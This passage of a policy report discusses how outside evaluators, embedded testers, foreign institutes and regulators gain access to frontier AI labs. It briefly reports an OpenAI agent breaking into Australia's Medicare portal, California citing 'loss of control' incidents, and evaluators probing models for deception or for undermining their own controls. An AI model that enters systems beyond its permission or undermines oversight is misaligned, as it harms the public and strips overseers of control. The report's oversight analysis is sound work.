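The best-documented loss is results that other researchers can build on. CAISI's publication halt cut these off on a known date, though it may take a year or two for people to notice the absence of studies that can no longer be done. Private evaluators do not fully replace these results. METR spent about 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most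 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic redacted details of the speedup because they were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster, according to Sam McCandlish, one of its founders. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This matters because, as METR notes, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another team might have read it differently.

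The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this kind of secrecy makes safety standards harder to develop. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and a lab's training may have taught its models only to do well on the usual tests. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants already agree on the rules, but researchers studying loss of control still have to work out theirs, and they need to see one another's evidence to do it.

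### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the leading labs, and Anthropic committed to hosting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". These *embedded evaluators* could observe a model during training and internal use, instead of testing it only for a week or two before launch.

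Anthropic acted first, in October, when it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

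Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has this level of access while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic's stated aim, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

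OpenAI named four groups on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment, or the controls on them, during training, testing and internal use.
- METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
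- Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.

These are useful projects with experienced groups, but they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects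 the relationships to deepen.

The limits on conversation could weaken Apollo's evaluations, since employees often know which test an outsider has forgotten to ask about. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they can discuss anything substantial. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a safeguard Apollo obtained in return, which lets it disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe such limits as essential.

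Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish any results about that model. This restriction matters more for early warning. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, but the public, and any government without its own access, will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released.

The labs also haven't agreed on how to pay for this work. METR takes no payment from them, though they give it access and computing credits, and Transluce is not taking money for its pilot. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and Accenture sells Claude to its clients, so it has a commercial interest in Claude passing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*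 mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

METR's record suggests that an evaluator can criticize a lab and keep its access. METR (2026) publicly concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of any evaluator. But one case can't show what other labs would do. Anthropic had also just made a public promise that it needed a respected evaluator to keep.

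Deeper access also makes evaluators more attractive targets for thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes nobody got sensitive information, but it treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security. A government would hesitate to give weapons secrets to a small nonprofit even if its staff had clearances.

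### Other governments and outside researchers

Britain and Australia agreed on 25 May 2026 that their AI institutes would work together under a new memorandum. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* lists information sharing on frontier capabilities, joint research, common testing practices and possible staff exchanges. Exchanges could help a newer institute train people faster than it could alone. The announcement does not mention access to any lab's models, which the two governments could not promise each other.

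The limits of such a pact became clear within a month, when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal and the British institute had no warning to pass on. Both institutes also depend on the same few American companies, so if the White House asked a company to hold back a model, both could be left without it.

Independent researchers can test released products without asking any government or lab, but breaking a chatbot's safeguards may violate its terms of service. A company can close the researcher's account, as one did to a GAO investigator, or threaten to sue.

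*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing three practices from software security. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programs with a *safe harbor*, a promise not to punish people who follow the rules. A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect.

A safe harbor needs careful wording, because criminals could also claim to be researchers. Rules that require prompt private reporting and forbid the use of other people's data would exclude most of them. With a safe harbor, thousands of people could look for flaws that a team of six would miss. But they would start after release, without a helpful-only model, so their work could not replace testing before release.

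### Access that a lab can't refuse

Some governments have stopped relying on consent. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can:

- demand documents and other information from the company
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access this requires, including source code
- order a company to correct a violation, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model
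- fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher

The Commission would naturally start with an information request, which has to state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines. If the Commission asked a lab for all its cyber test results on a model, the lab would risk a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer, whereas under a voluntary memorandum it could send a summary or nothing. The Commission can then evaluate the model if the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company obeys the Act. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

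These powers are broad, but using them takes time. The Commission has to consult representatives of national governments before it evaluates a model, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The Act also does not require labs to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

American states have chosen narrower duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours or face fines. Under a voluntary agreement, a lab can choose not to report an incident. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so a lab can't skip a year after a bad result.

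California's auditor registry addresses a different weakness: labs now choose their evaluators with little outside check on who is qualified. A public registry can set conditions for auditors and expose conflicts of interest, but it doesn't by itself give auditors access to labs. The state's 2025 transparency law does more to encourage candor, because it protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It doesn't protect employees who report their concerns to a private evaluator.

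A state can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A court can order a company to hand over internal records, which no memorandum can do. But lawsuits deal with past events and can take years.

### How the substitutes compare

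| Substitute | Access | Independence | Threat knowledge | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluators working from outside | What the lab allows, often for days or weeks | Mixed; the lab chooses whom to invite | Strong on AI, little that is classified | None |
| Embedded evaluators | The deepest available, but uneven between labs | Mixed; the lab can redact and sometimes pays | The same | None, though some can publicize a refusal |
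| Other countries' institutes | Often good in Britain, by consent | High from the labs, lower from American pressure | Their own agencies' secrets, and what allies share | None over an American lab's unreleased model |
| Outside researchers with a safe harbor | Released products only | High | Usually public sources only | None |
| European Commission | Up to source code, for models on the European market | High from the labs | Depends partly on member states | Strong |
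| Auditors under state law | Depends on the law | Better if the state sets conditions | Usually little | The law can require the audit |

None of the substitutes is strong in every column. The most obvious combination pairs embedded evaluators, who know the model, with an agency that knows the threat. The federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists recommended for judging the government's own cyber threshold could connect the two. They include MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already work for the agencies that hold the secrets. But they would still need a lab's consent or a new law to get access to the model.

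### Would compulsion end candor?

Opponents of compulsory access say that governments would get more documents but less candid information. Much of the most useful testing so far has involved cooperation that a statute would be unlikely to require, such as OpenAI's weekly meetings with UK AISI's testers. If OpenAI's engineers had been answering a regulator that could fine their employer, lawyers would probably have checked every message. California's lawsuit gives labs another reason to be careful about what they write down.

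Another part of the objection is that formal requests are slow. A lab and an institute can change a test plan in an afternoon, while a formal request needs a legal basis and a deadline, and may be appealed. A law may also lock in today's testing methods, and annual audits based on a poor test would produce paperwork without making anyone safer. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests become less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

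Supporters of compulsion answer that labs are least likely to consent to testing when they expect bad results. A lab that expects a clean result loses little by inviting testers in. If its own engineers suspect that a new model is dangerous, an outside test could stop the launch, but that is also when the public most needs the test. Mythos 5.1 partly fits this worry, because the earlier version had behaved badly in Britain's own tests. But if the White House asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, the case is stronger evidence that Britain's consent-based access is weak than that a lab wanted to hide something.

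Voluntary terms also let each lab decide how much its promises commit it to. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar pledges in September, but by November their evaluators had very different rights. A law could guarantee evaluators the same minimum rights at both labs, and at labs that had made no pledge.

Aviation suggests that mandatory reporting can coexist with candor. Airlines have to report accidents, yet pilots still tell NASA about their own mistakes because NASA can't punish them. Legal powers also have limits, since the FAA had them and still did not uncover the simulator result that Boeing kept to itself.

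The two sides may therefore need different rules for different information. It makes sense to require labs to disclose the basic facts they have most reason to hide, such as serious incidents, bad test results and the existence of a dangerous new model. Weekly meetings and tentative worries are more useful when people offer them voluntarily, preferably to a body that can't fine anyone. Some tension would remain, because an engineer's tentative worry may within days become an incident the lab has to report.

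### Is much lost at all?

A break with government would arguably matter little. Labs do most of the testing themselves, and private groups now see more of a lab's inner workings than CAISI or UK AISI is known to have seen. METR's *Featured Research* lists six pieces of work with AI companies between October 2025 and August 2026, including an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In the same period CAISI published no evaluation devoted to an American model. Transformer found no weakness credited to CAISI in three safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic.

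This view is probably right about who runs the most tests, but it is weaker on why labs give private evaluators access. OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. A lab that no longer expected officials to ask about its evaluators could give the evaluators less time, or not follow up a six-week pilot. Anthropic's commitment might well survive, though, since Amodei made it more than two weeks before the accord.

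The private groups also can't supply the knowledge governments keep secret. METR's six people at Anthropic may soon understand Claude better than any official does, but they couldn't tell whether one of its answers about a dangerous microbe would help a real weapons program.
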